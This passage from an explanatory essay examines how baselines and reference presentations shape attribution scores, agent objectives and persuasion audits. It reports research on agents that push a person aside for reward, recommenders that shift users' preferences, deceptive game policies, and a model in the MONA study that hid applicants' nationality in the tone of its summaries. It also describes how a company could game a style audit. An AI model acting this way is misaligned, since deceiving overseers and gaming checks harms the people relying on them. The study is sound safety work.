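| The path or sampling strategy | TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for tree models |
| Which axioms the method satisfies | Completeness, symmetry and several others |
| Approximation error and randomness | Exact computation, no sampling error |
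| A sanity check | The scores change almost completely when the model's weights are random |
| A test of faithfulness or stability | An error of 0.012 when the inputs change slightly at random |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt ratio are correlated, so the method gives too little credit to their joint effect |

Sarpong and Commey propose the list for authors and reviewers, but it is not an agreed standard. Authors who followed it would state a baseline for every score. Omitting the baseline is probably the most common fault and the easiest to fix.

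However, a report could satisfy all ten items and still explain a rejection by comparing the applicant with the wrong people. In Sarpong and Commey's own example, the references come from the training data in general, much like the group of all applicants in the Lending Club case, where income and debt ratio got 0.00. Sarpong and Commey want readers to be able to judge whether an attribution suits the user's question, but none of the items covers who the user is or what they want to know.

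The claim of no sampling error is also doubtful. TreeSHAP is exact for a given set of references, but another 1,000 drawn from the training data would give slightly different scores, and Merrick and Taly's formula gives the size of the difference. The checklist also doesn't cover whether the average fairly summarizes the single comparisons, so a report on the bike-rental model could give only the hour's 3 rentals.

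An audit of an AI message could adapt the list and also state who chose the reference presentation and whether they chose it before seeing the readers' beliefs. It should publish those beliefs, such as 70% after the message and 58% after the plain version, along with both texts. A regulator who prefers a different reference would then need to test only that one and could subtract the resulting belief from 70% to get the new presentation effect, provided that the readers were comparable.

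## Testing a baseline requires another baseline

A test that showed which baseline gives the most accurate attributions would settle some of these disagreements. Nobody can check the scores directly, because nobody knows how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. Researchers check them indirectly by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output falls. But they have to fill the removed pixels with something, such as black or a blur, and this filler is itself a baseline, chosen in addition to the one used to compute the scores.

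### Deletion and insertion tests

The deletion test starts with the whole photograph. A computer replaces the pixels with filler, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the model's output after each step. Suppose the model initially gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a boat, and the computer replaces a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one attribution method's scores, the output falls to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.275. With another method's scores, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.45. The first method does better on the test because the pixels it ranked highest mattered more to the output.

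The insertion test starts with only filler and restores the photograph's pixels, again highest-scoring first, so a higher average is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses the usual fillers, which are zeros for deletion and a blurred copy for insertion. Both are also familiar attribution baselines, so the test itself uses baselines.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used an ablation test, a version of the deletion test, to compare baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. The filler was either an average colour or a blurred copy. Baselines drawn from training photographs or uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline matched them when the filler was also a blur. This is unsurprising because a blurred baseline gives no credit to the pixels that a blur filler leaves unchanged. The article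 raises the possibility that uniform noise would gain a similar advantage from a noise filler, but doesn't test it.

Another version removed a box of pixels around the centre of the highlighted area. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. The article suggests this is because the main object is usually in the middle of a photograph anyway.

Judging the maps by eye is no more reliable. The same article describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits in which the top left corner indicated the correct answer. The network relied on that corner, but a map produced by a simple edge detector looked right to people because it traced the digit.

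### Rankings that change with the filler

*Back to the Baseline* ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs and ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on the filler. It warns that someone could choose a filler to make a particular method look good.

It also proves that the problem exists for linear models. Take f(x₁, x₂) = 5x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.1, 0.9). With zero as the filler, replacing x₁ lowers the output by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and replacing x₂ lowers it by 0.9. Each change is the weight times the value, so zero filling favours methods that score features this way, including integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Now suppose the filler adds random noise between 0 and 1, which averages ½. The output changes by 2.5 on average for x₁ and by 0.5 for x₂, regardless of their values. The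 best ranking of the features then depends only on the weights, and the study finds that noise filling favours methods that score features by their gradients alone. Both results are exact, so a larger sample of photographs wouldn't remove the conflict.

Insertion rankings were far more consistent than deletion rankings, staying much the same across 11 fillers and 14,000 explanations. This agreement is weak evidence that the insertion test is reliable, because all 11 fillers can share the same fault. Images that were far out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the network's training data, contributed 80% of the insertion score, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. The insertion test starts with an image made entirely of filler, so methods score well mostly by quickly making the image resemble the training data. On a second type of network, the insertion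 rankings were less stable. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score had been proposed as a steadier test, but the result still depended on the filler.

Researchers can avoid unfamiliar images by removing the pixels from the training data too and retraining the network. But they are then testing a different network. The 2020 article describes a model that uses only one of two nearly identical features. An attribution method correctly gives that feature all the credit. If researchers remove that feature and retrain the model, it uses the other one and performs just as well, so the correct attribution looks wrong.

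### Removing information while staying realistic

*Back to the Baseline* sets two requirements for a filler. It should remove information, measured by how far the network's raw class scores fall. It should also keep the image realistic for the network, measured by the distance to the most similar training photograph in the network's internal representation. None of the existing fillers met both requirements, and those that removed more information generally produced less realistic images. Many fillers also contained information of their own, since the network confidently assigned a class to most of them when the image was nothing but filler.

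An image generator could fill the gaps with something plausible. The study objects to this with the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The deletion test removes the snow first, and the generator, given a dog in a winter scene, paints in more snow. The picture stays realistic but still contains the information the network uses.

The study therefore proposes a filler that depends on the network but not on the photograph. A computer adjusts an image until the activity in the network's second-to-last layer is close to zero, while keeping the balance of coarse and fine detail found in an average photograph. The resulting image looks very different from one network to another. This filler gives a better trade-off than the others but doesn't eliminate it, and the computer may not find the best possible image.

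Part of this improvement follows from how the filler is made. The network computes its class scores from the layer that the method pushes towards zero, so the filler should do well on a measure based on those scores. Doing well on both measures also doesn't show that the filler gives the correct ranking of attribution methods, because that ranking is still unknown.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) give different advice in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, but it concerns the baseline used to compute the scores, not the filler. They recommend a baseline that lies among realistic data, is as close as possible to the input, and to which the network assigns equal probabilities for two classes. A path from a distant baseline may cross the boundary between the classes several times, which mixes gradients from different parts of the boundary. To find candidates,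 their algorithm starts from an example and repeatedly steps towards random examples of whichever class the network currently assigns the lower probability, until the prediction reaches 50%.

They tested this only with integrated gradients on synthetic data, including 2,500 simulated brain images. The closest baseline gave only positive scores, while others gave a mixture of positive and negative ones, and they take this as a sign of reliable attributions. A linear model gives reason for doubt. The shortest way to its boundary runs in the direction of the weights, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ = k × wᵢ, where k is the same for every feature. Each feature's score is then proportional to

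wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) = k × wᵢ²

A square is never negative, so the scores for any input in the class being explained can't be negative, whether or not they are useful. Only k changes between these inputs, so they all get the same split of credit. The positive scores follow from the choice of baseline, so they can't be evidence for it.

### What a neutral rewrite has to keep

A filler only has to remove information and look realistic, but a neutral rewrite of a message must remove the style under test, keep every fact and still read like something a person would send. The bare list in the running example removes a lot of style, but someone who asks about a lump in their neck may find five numbered facts with no greeting odd. They might trust the reply less because it seems careless, or more because it looks official.

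Suppose the oddness alone lowers the reader's belief by 4 points, so an equally plain text that seemed normal would have left the reader at 54% instead of 50%. Then 4 of the 20 points in the presentation effect come from the oddness of the reference, and only 16 come from the style of the actual message. Cautious prose would seem less odd, but it keeps more of the original style. Oddness also depends on the reader, much as the emptiest image depends on the network. A doctor who reads terse lists of findings all day may not find them odd.

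Missing facts can also distort the result. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports a similar fault in tests of attribution methods for language models. Deleting words outright can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so one existing test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A method that scores every word 0.8 then keeps about 80% of the text, while one that scores every word 0.4 keeps about 40%. The output will usually stay closer to the original with the first method, even though neither method's scores distinguish important words from unimportant ones. Huang and Chan adjust the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. An auditor should similarly check that each rewrite has the same facts, because omissions may otherwise cause some of the difference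 in belief.

### Language models as rewriters

An auditor with thousands of messages would probably have a language model write the neutral versions. Price (2026), in *AI writing tools don't always preserve meaning*, reported in July that three of four models had shifted the meaning of people's posts while improving them. The underlying study is *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* by Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), who gave language models short texts by people on 13 contested topics, such as abortion and gun control. In one task, they asked the models to improve a post, make it more engaging or polish it, and collected five responses to each request. They also told the models to keep the user's "voice and meaning".

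Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the shift was the new score minus the old one. Google's gemma-3-12b-it shifted posts in favour of every topic in this task except atheism. Models from Meta and Mistral behaved similarly, while Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was mostly neutral. In one example, a sarcastic remark by a feminist became a proud declaration, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

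The main analysis left out posts that changed sides when rewritten, because a user would be unlikely to publish a text that contradicts them. An auditor who rewrites messages in bulk might not notice these reversals. When gemma-3-12b-it rewrote the posts, 61% of those against feminism came out in favour of it, while only 0.4% of those in favour came out against. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 30% and 1.3%.

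Some of these changes may be errors by the classifiers, which judge a text by its similarity to labelled examples and might mistake a polished, upbeat tone for support. The study also asked for better writing, and a request for neutral writing could cause different shifts. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that a model told to keep the content fixed will do so. A model asked to remove an assistant's style may also write in much the same style itself, like the image generator that replaces snow with snow.

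### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a way to cancel some of these side effects. They study reward models, which score an assistant's responses and help to train it, and want to know how much a single attribute affects the score. A language model rewrites each response to change that attribute, but it often changes other things too. So they have it rewrite the rewrite to restore the attribute, and compare the two rewritten versions:

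effect = score of the second rewrite − score of the first rewrite

They tested this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of 0. Over the whole set of reviews, comparing two rewrites gave an effect near zero however many typos they added, while comparing the original with one rewrite became less accurate as the typos increased.

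In the running example, the actual message leaves the reader at 70%, and a rewrite in cautious plain prose leaves them at 58%. Suppose a model rewrites the plain version in the original assured style, and the result leaves a similar reader at 66%. The presentation effect falls from 12 points (70 − 58) to 8 (66 − 58). The other 4 points would come from something that the first rewrite lost and the second didn't restore, such as a detail about the evidence.

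Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if two assumptions hold. The first is that the side effects follow the same pattern in both directions. A model that corrects typos satisfies this, because the second rewrite has no typos left to correct. A model that pushes a text towards one side of a debate may not, since the second rewrite could push it further. If each rewrite added 3 points to the reader's belief, the first rewrite would be 3 points too high and the second 6, so the comparison would overstate the style's effect by 3 points.

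The other assumption is that side effects and the attribute don't interact. This is often doubtful for messages, because a missing detail might matter more in an assured message than in a cautious one. Reber and colleagues also accept that rewrite quality is subjective. Their experiments used reward models and a sentiment classifier, not human readers. The double rewrite is a useful check on a neutral version, but it can't make the reference neutral, because someone still has to tell the model what "neutral" means.

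### Choosing a reference that clears the message

If no test can identify the right reference, a company that wants a low presentation effect can choose a reference that produces one. In the running example, it would choose the average assistant style (1 point) or its previous model (−4) over cautious prose (12) or the bare list (20). The company's critics could choose the bare list to get a high effect.

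A rule that requires cautious, plain prose still lets a company choose which rewrite to use. Suppose readers' belief after seeing such a rewrite varies from one rewrite to another, in a bell curve with a mean of 58% and a standard deviation of 4 points. If a company commissions ten rewrites and reports only the most persuasive, that one will leave readers at about 64% on average. The presentation effect then drops from 12 points to about 6, below the 10-point threshold, even though every rewrite may be honest.

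Fixing the exact reference text before anyone measures beliefs would prevent this selection, but fixing only the type of reference would still let the company choose among rewrites. A company that has already run private tests can also propose a favourable reference in advance. A fixed rule may also be weak. If the reference is always the previous model, three new releases could all pass even though each leaves readers 9 points more convinced than the last, for a total of 27 points.

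Advance notice also gives a company something to train against. Møller and colleagues do this openly with attribution methods, training a network to produce scores that do well on the insertion test. This is reasonable if the test measures what people want, but it ties the scores to the test's filler. A company could likewise train its assistant until its messages and their neutral rewrites leave readers with similar beliefs. The assistant might come to rely less on style, as a regulator would hope, or it might move its influence into whatever the rewriter leaves unchanged. If the rewriter keeps the order of the facts, the assistant can put the most alarming one first. If risk figures count as content, it can write only "cuts the risk by 50%", which the neutral version must keep.

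An auditor could make this harder by announcing only the type of reference. After the company submits its messages, independent writers would produce several rewrites, and the auditor would report the results for all of them. The company then couldn't pick a rewrite or train against a particular text. It could still learn what that type of rewrite usually leaves in place, so the auditor would have to change the type occasionally and retest old messages to keep the results comparable.

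## The default action in path-specific objectives

A badly chosen baseline can mislead whoever reads an attribution, but it doesn't change the model. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) build the baseline into the score that an AI agent learns to maximise, so a different baseline can produce an agent that behaves differently.

Path-specific objectives are meant to stop agents from using certain things as a means to an end. A content recommender, for example, can get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. The method uses a technique from causal inference to measure effects.

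### Effects along one path

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The diagram therefore has two routes from the drug to recovery, a direct arrow and a path through aspirin.

Suppose the manufacturer finds a way to remove the headaches and wants to know whether the drug would still work. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin wouldn't answer this, because people also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts. Pearl instead switches off the path from the drug to aspirin. Each patient takes the drug, but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it:

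direct effect = recovery(drug, usual aspirin) − recovery(no drug, usual aspirin)

"Usual" means the amount each patient takes under the reference treatment, which here is no drug. Pearl extends this to any set of paths. To define a path-specific effect, he lets a change spread along the chosen paths and holds everything that reaches the outcome by other paths at its reference value.

The choice of reference can change a drug's measured direct effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. With no drug as the reference, the patient is given the drug but still takes no aspirin, so the drug has no direct effect. With treatment as the reference, the patient stops the drug but keeps taking aspirin, and no longer recovers (assuming aspirin alone does nothing). The direct effect is then the whole effect. The results differ because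 the drug and the aspirin interact.

### Scoring an agent under a default action

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw similar diagrams for AI agents, with special nodes for the agent's decision and its reward. They prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control something only if a path runs from the decision through that thing to the reward. For a recommender rewarded for clicks, one such path runs through users' opinions. Posts that stir up strong emotions might make a user's later clicks easier to predict.

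Farquhar and colleagues apply this to delicate state, their term for parts of the world that deliberate pressure can easily harm and that are hard to write a good reward for. A person's political beliefs are an example. To reward a recommender for giving people the right beliefs, someone would first have to say which beliefs are right. It is easier to remove the recommender's incentive to change people's beliefs at all.

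Write a for the agent's action, a₀ for a default action, Z for the delicate state and U for the total reward. Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z(a)), where the delicate state responds to what the agent does. The path-specific effect that leaves out the delicate state is

U(a, Z(a₀)) − U(a₀, Z(a₀))

The second term is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action is best, and training can ignore it. But the default also appears in the first term, where it can change how the actions rank. The agent's score is the reward it would get if it took action a while the delicate state developed as though it had taken a₀.

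### Three ways to set the default

To calculate this score, designers have to estimate how the delicate state would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this and try them all on a simulated recommender.

| Default | What the designers need | Version for the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted policy acts in the agent's place | A good simulation of the whole system | Random recommendations |
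| The state follows a rule | Knowledge of how the state usually changes | Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at each step |
| The state stays fixed | A record of the state, and a reason to expect little change | Users keep their starting preferences |

They consider the trusted policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) the most principled option and the other two rougher substitutes. Everitt and colleagues had already proposed a version of the fixed state. They reward their recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so changing the user's opinions doesn't increase its reward.

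Whatever the default, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If it does, the agent can again influence its score through the delicate state. In the extreme case, the default is whatever the agent's own actions would bring about, and the objective is the same as in ordinary training.

### The person on the path

In Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 point for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path.

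An agent with ordinary training pushes the person, takes the short route and earns 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues also calculate a second score, which the agent never sees, that subtracts 11 points for the push and leaves the agent with −1.

An agent was then trained with the path-specific objective and a fixed default, in which the person stays where they are. Under this default, the short way is worth nothing whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long way and gets 1 point on both scores.

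In another version, the agent acted at random 10% of the time and sometimes pushed the person by accident. Once the person was in the river, the agent took the short way. It averaged 1.43 points, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty. The gap of 0.53 is about a twentieth of the 11-point penalty, which suggests a push in roughly 5% of runs. Farquhar and colleagues count it as an advantage that the agent responds to changes in the delicate state without having a reason to cause them.

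Another default could lead to different behaviour even in this small world. Suppose the designers used a rule that the person will soon walk on. The short way would count as clear from the next step, so the agent would expect 10 points and wouldn't take the long way. If the rule was wrong, the agent could wait forever. It would also have no reason to avoid pushing the person, because waiting and pushing would get the same score.

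### Ten types of user

The second experiment uses a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a recommender picks articles for a sample of users and earns 1 point per click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and users become more interested in the topics they see. Every 10 steps, the simulation replaces the worst recommenders in a population with copies of the best. This selection favours recommenders whose users have become easy to predict.

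Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. When they picked the best recommenders by the clicks each would have got under default preferences, users' preferences drifted less from their starting point than with ordinary training. The three defaults reduced the drift by similar amounts, though random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. None noticeably harmed accuracy or changed how loyalty developed, and each added less than 15% to training time.

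So the choice of baseline doesn't always matter, even when the baseline is part of what an agent learns from. This is probably because all three defaults leave out the changes that the recommender itself caused and that ordinary selection had been rewarding. The defaults replace those changes with different things, but a recommender that suits users' original tastes will probably also suit slightly different ones.

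None of the defaults stopped the drift completely. Even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users come to like what they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they show users the same topics more often. The 2020 study proposed another remedy, context swapping, which keeps moving recommenders to new groups of users so that they benefit less from changes they have caused. In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, this slowed learning and reduced drift at first, but later it improved accuracy, which led to more drift.

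*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) judges a recommender's safety by comparing it with random recommendations. It calls the preference changes that users would undergo with a random recommender "natural" and flags recommenders that cause very different ones. It acknowledges that any list of safe changes will probably be incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. But if random recommendations also change what people like, those changes are not clearly natural. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral, because people form their preferences partly through those interactions.

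### Blocking style without blocking explanation

For messages, the path to block runs from presentation to the reader's belief. Blocking every path from the message to that belief would block too much, as Sahbane, Ward and Åslund found with two simple games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023).

In the first game, a player who is strong 90% of the time and weak the rest chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice and decides whether to attack. With ordinary training, the player learns to always defend, which deceives the opponent whenever the player is weak. When Sahbane and colleagues blocked the path from the player's choice to the opponent's, the player learned to retreat when weak.

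In the second game, the player sees a number and sends a report to a partner, who bets on what the number is. The player earns a reward only through the partner's bet. Blocking the path prevented deception here too, but the player learned nothing, because no report could affect its reward. An assistant trained this way would have no reason to explain anything.

Sahbane and colleagues got better results with a method called shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and accepts it only if it passes. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. But it has to start from a policy known to be safe, and it judges the player's intent by comparison with such a policy, so it also has a baseline.

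### Evidence or an anecdote?

Suppose an agent earns more the more strongly a reader believes some claim. With the path from presentation to belief blocked, a message with content c and presentation p gets the score

Y(c, p₀)

The score uses the belief the reader would have after seeing the same content in the reference presentation. The score doesn't depend on the actual presentation p, so the agent can't raise it by making its message warmer, longer or more assured.

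The agent still has to choose the content. In the running example, the evidence leaves the reader at 50% as a bare list and at 69% in the average style of current assistants. Suppose the agent could instead tell an anecdote about one person's experience, which would leave the reader at 45% as a bare list and at 74% in the average style. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Content | Score with the bare list as reference | Score with the average style as reference | Difference |
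|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 50 | 69 | 19 |
| Anecdote | 45 | 74 | 29 |
| *The agent chooses* | *Evidence* | *Anecdote* | |

The agent has no incentive to use style under either reference, so both versions of the objective work as intended. But the agent learns to give people evidence under one reference and to tell them stories under the other. The choice of reference therefore changes what readers are told, whereas in the case of the rejected loan applicant it changed the question being answered but not the lender's model.

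The choice flips because the average style adds 29 points to the anecdote but only 19 to the evidence. If it added the same amount to both, the evidence would stay 5 points ahead. The recommender experiment may have avoided such a flip because the recommenders ranked similarly under all three defaults.

A reference distribution has the same problem. If the average style has weight w and the bare list has weight 1 − w, the evidence scores 50 + 19w and the anecdote scores 45 + 29w. The scores are equal at w = ½, so the agent chooses the anecdote when w is greater than ½.

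The reference p₀ canceled out for two presentations of the same content, but it doesn't here, because the difference in score is now Y(c₁, p₀) − Y(c₂, p₀).

The plainest reference can favour an anecdote over evidence. Suppose the earlier statistical argument, which needs a clear layout, leaves the reader at 42% as a bare list and 76% in that layout, while the anecdote leaves the reader at 45% and 74%. The bare list then favours the anecdote, and the clear layout favours the evidence. Designers could compare the agent's options under several references before training. If the ranking changes, they need another basis for choosing between kinds of content, such as whether the content gives readers good grounds for believing the claim.

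### References that respond to the message

The rule that the default must not depend on the agent's action is harder to follow with messages than it sounds. If a language model produces the reference version by toning down whatever the agent wrote, the agent could learn to exploit what the rewriter leaves unchanged, just as a company could. Using the average style of current assistants as the default has a similar weakness if the average includes the agent's own messages and the designers keep updating it.

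Freezing the rewriting model wouldn't solve this, because a frozen model still reads the agent's message. An experiment in Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), *MONA*, shows how this can go wrong. A language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

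With ordinary training, the model learned to encode applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for an otherwise identical Welsh one. The MONA method prevented this by training each step only on its own immediate reward, which included an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be later. But when the researchers based that judgement on a frozen model's decisions, the model being trained again learned to encode nationality in tone, and the frozen model responded to it.

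MONA removes the incentive to influence later states, so designers don't have to specify a default for those states. Instead, they need an overseer's judgement that doesn't depend on what actually happens later. MONA also can't fix faults that take only one step, such as an assistant telling users what they want to hear. A single message that persuades through its tone would be another such fault, so MONA can't replace the reference presentation there.

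### Effects that experiments can't measure

Researchers can estimate the score for a single message with a fixed reference presentation by showing the reference version to a random group of readers and asking what they believe. When there is more than one step, researchers can't work out most path-specific effects, even from perfect experiments, unless they make further assumptions.

In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) use AZT, an AIDS drug, to show why experiments can't always identify a path-specific effect. In their example, AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival directly and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as they would have without AZT. They need to know whether a patient gets pneumonia with AZT, for the direct path, and whether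 the same patient would have had it without AZT, for the path through antibiotics. Researchers can't observe both in one patient, even in an experiment, and group averages don't show how the two are related.

Avin and colleagues call pneumonia a "recanting witness" because it has to take a different value on each path. They prove that experiments can't, in general, identify the effect when a diagram contains such a variable, but can when it contains none and no hidden common causes link the variables.

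A recanting witness can easily arise in a conversation. Suppose an assistant's first answer prompts a follow-up question, and designers treat the user's trust in the assistant as delicate. The question affects what the assistant explains next, which the objective allows, and how the user's trust develops, which should follow the default. Scoring therefore requires the user's actual question on the path through the explanation, and the question they would have asked after the default answer on the path through trust.

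Research in 2026 hasn't removed this obstacle. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes such effects as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) gives a sufficient set of assumptions. One is that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds, such as a patient's life with a treatment and without it. Nobody can check this directly, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't.

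A simulation avoids the problem because researchers can run both worlds with the same random events. This let Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use their objective in both experiments. To do the same, designers of an assistant would need simulated readers who respond to style as real readers do, and those would be hard to build.

### Style that comes with the content

A message's content also influences its presentation. Statistics tend to come in tables and personal experiences in stories. If the default presentation is the one the default content would have had, content becomes a recanting witness even in a single message, because it affects belief both directly and through presentation.

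Using one reference presentation for all content avoids this, but some presentations don't suit some content. An anecdote rewritten as a bare list might read "one patient took the drug" and "the patient recovered in a week". The list keeps the facts but is hardly an anecdote. The score of 45% is fair if the story form counts as presentation. If it counts as content, the list leaves out some of what it was supposed to keep, and the score is too low.

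### Side effects on the reader

Blocking a path in the objective removes the agent's incentive to influence the reader through it, but the influence can still occur. An agent trained with the bare list as its reference may still send the evidence in the assured style of the running example. It might have picked up that style in earlier training, and the new objective gives it no reason to change. The reader would then end up at 70%, a presentation effect of 20 points, although the agent had nothing to gain from it.

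Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a delicate state stable if unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but stays shut under random fumbling. Their method is safe only for stable states, and they consider stability hard to prove. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. But they also describe a user who happens to find radicalising content the most interesting. A recommender that selects only for interesting content could radicalise that user without any incentive to do so.

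Designers could avoid the side effect of the assured style by sending readers the reference version of each message. The presentation effect measured against that reference would be zero, but every reader would get a bare list, including those who need a clearer explanation.

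## Persuasion experiments that keep the facts and change the presentation

Someone who has read one version of a text already knows the facts when they read another, so experimenters divide people into groups, usually at random, show each group a different text and compare the average answers. The text shown to the control group is the baseline. It may be about another subject, the original of a rewritten article, or the same facts in a plainer style.

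### Control messages about skiing

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. Some read a message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, early OpenAI language models. Others read one by an ordinary person, or an AI message that a person had picked as the best of five. The control groups read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. The table shows how many points more each kind of message raised support than the control text did.

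| Policy | Participants | AI message | Person's message | AI message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban in public places | 1,203 | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 2,016 | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| One of four others, such as a carbon tax | 1,610 | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

All these effects are statistically significant. The irrelevant text corrects for any change that comes merely from answering the same questions twice, since both groups do that. But it gives the control group neither the arguments nor the style they came in, so the effect is

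Y(c, p) − Y(unrelated text)

In the running example, this is the whole 30-point change of mind, though the facts alone produced only part of it. A message whose facts alone produced all 30 points would get the same result. Adding participants wouldn't help distinguish the two messages, because no group reads the same arguments in a different presentation.

The control text cancels out when the AI's messages are compared directly with people's. For the smoking ban, the difference is 3.62 − 3.36 = 0.26 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.60 to 2.12. In Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Robb Willer, one of the researchers, says that only the content of the essays varied. His description counts style as part of content, because the AI's and people's messages differed in both. The AI's messages were longer, averaging 237 words against 200, and hardly ever used "I".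 Readers thought their authors were better informed, more logical and less angry, but that the human authors told more vivid stories.

These differences may have cancelled each other out. Bai and colleagues found signs that the AI's messages were more persuasive for seeming factual and calm, while people's messages were more persuasive for seeming original. They warn that this kind of analysis is poor at identifying causes, but their finding is still a good reason not to treat a difference near zero as proof that style had no effect.

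Some persuasion experiments still use control conversations on unrelated topics. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a study of 171 people, found AI persuaders more effective than such controls, both in writing and in speech. Comparing the spoken conversations with written ones on the same topics would come closer to measuring the effect of presentation.

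### Four ways to deliver an argument

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to hold the arguments constant. They had GPT-4 try to persuade Americans about immigration (1,862 people) or about political topics in schools (1,819 people), arguing against each participant's existing view if they had one. It did this in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
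- a single message tailored to the participant's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from therapy that uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change

The analysis pooled two control groups, which read a message or had a conversation about board games. Participants answered three policy questions before and after. Compared with the controls, the other participants' attitudes moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the AI's position, except that the motivational interview had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration.

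Compared with the generic message, neither tailoring nor conversation clearly added anything, although the experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. So a tailored message had an effect of roughly 3 points when compared with a text on board games, but no detectable effect when compared with a generic message on the same issue.

The experiment by Argyle and colleagues is fairly strong evidence that tailoring and short conversations add little to persuasion, but we can learn almost nothing about tone from it, because they deliberately kept the tone consistent. They varied who the message was written for and whether the participant could reply. Tailoring may also have changed the content, because GPT-4 was told to make the strongest argument for each person.

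To check that the arguments stayed the same, the researchers turned each text into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and plotted them in two dimensions. The full texts formed a separate cluster for each method, which showed that the presentation differed. The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o, summarise each text's core argument in one sentence, and plotted the summaries the same way. The summaries from the four methods overlapped strongly, so the researchers concluded that the content was largely the same.

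The check is too coarse to establish that, because a one-sentence summary keeps the position and perhaps the main reason but loses the supporting facts. GPT-4 gave no new information or arguments in the motivational interviews, yet the summaries of those conversations overlapped with the rest, so overlap doesn't show that the other three methods used the same arguments. A stricter test would list every claim in each text and compare the lists.

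The small effects also matter when setting a threshold. In the experiments by Bai and Argyle, whole messages moved people by about 5 points at most. Such a message could have an average presentation effect of 10 points only if the same facts in the reference presentation would have moved readers at least 5 points the other way. Nearly every message of this kind would therefore fall below the 10-point threshold in the running example and pass.

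### A rewritten article against its original

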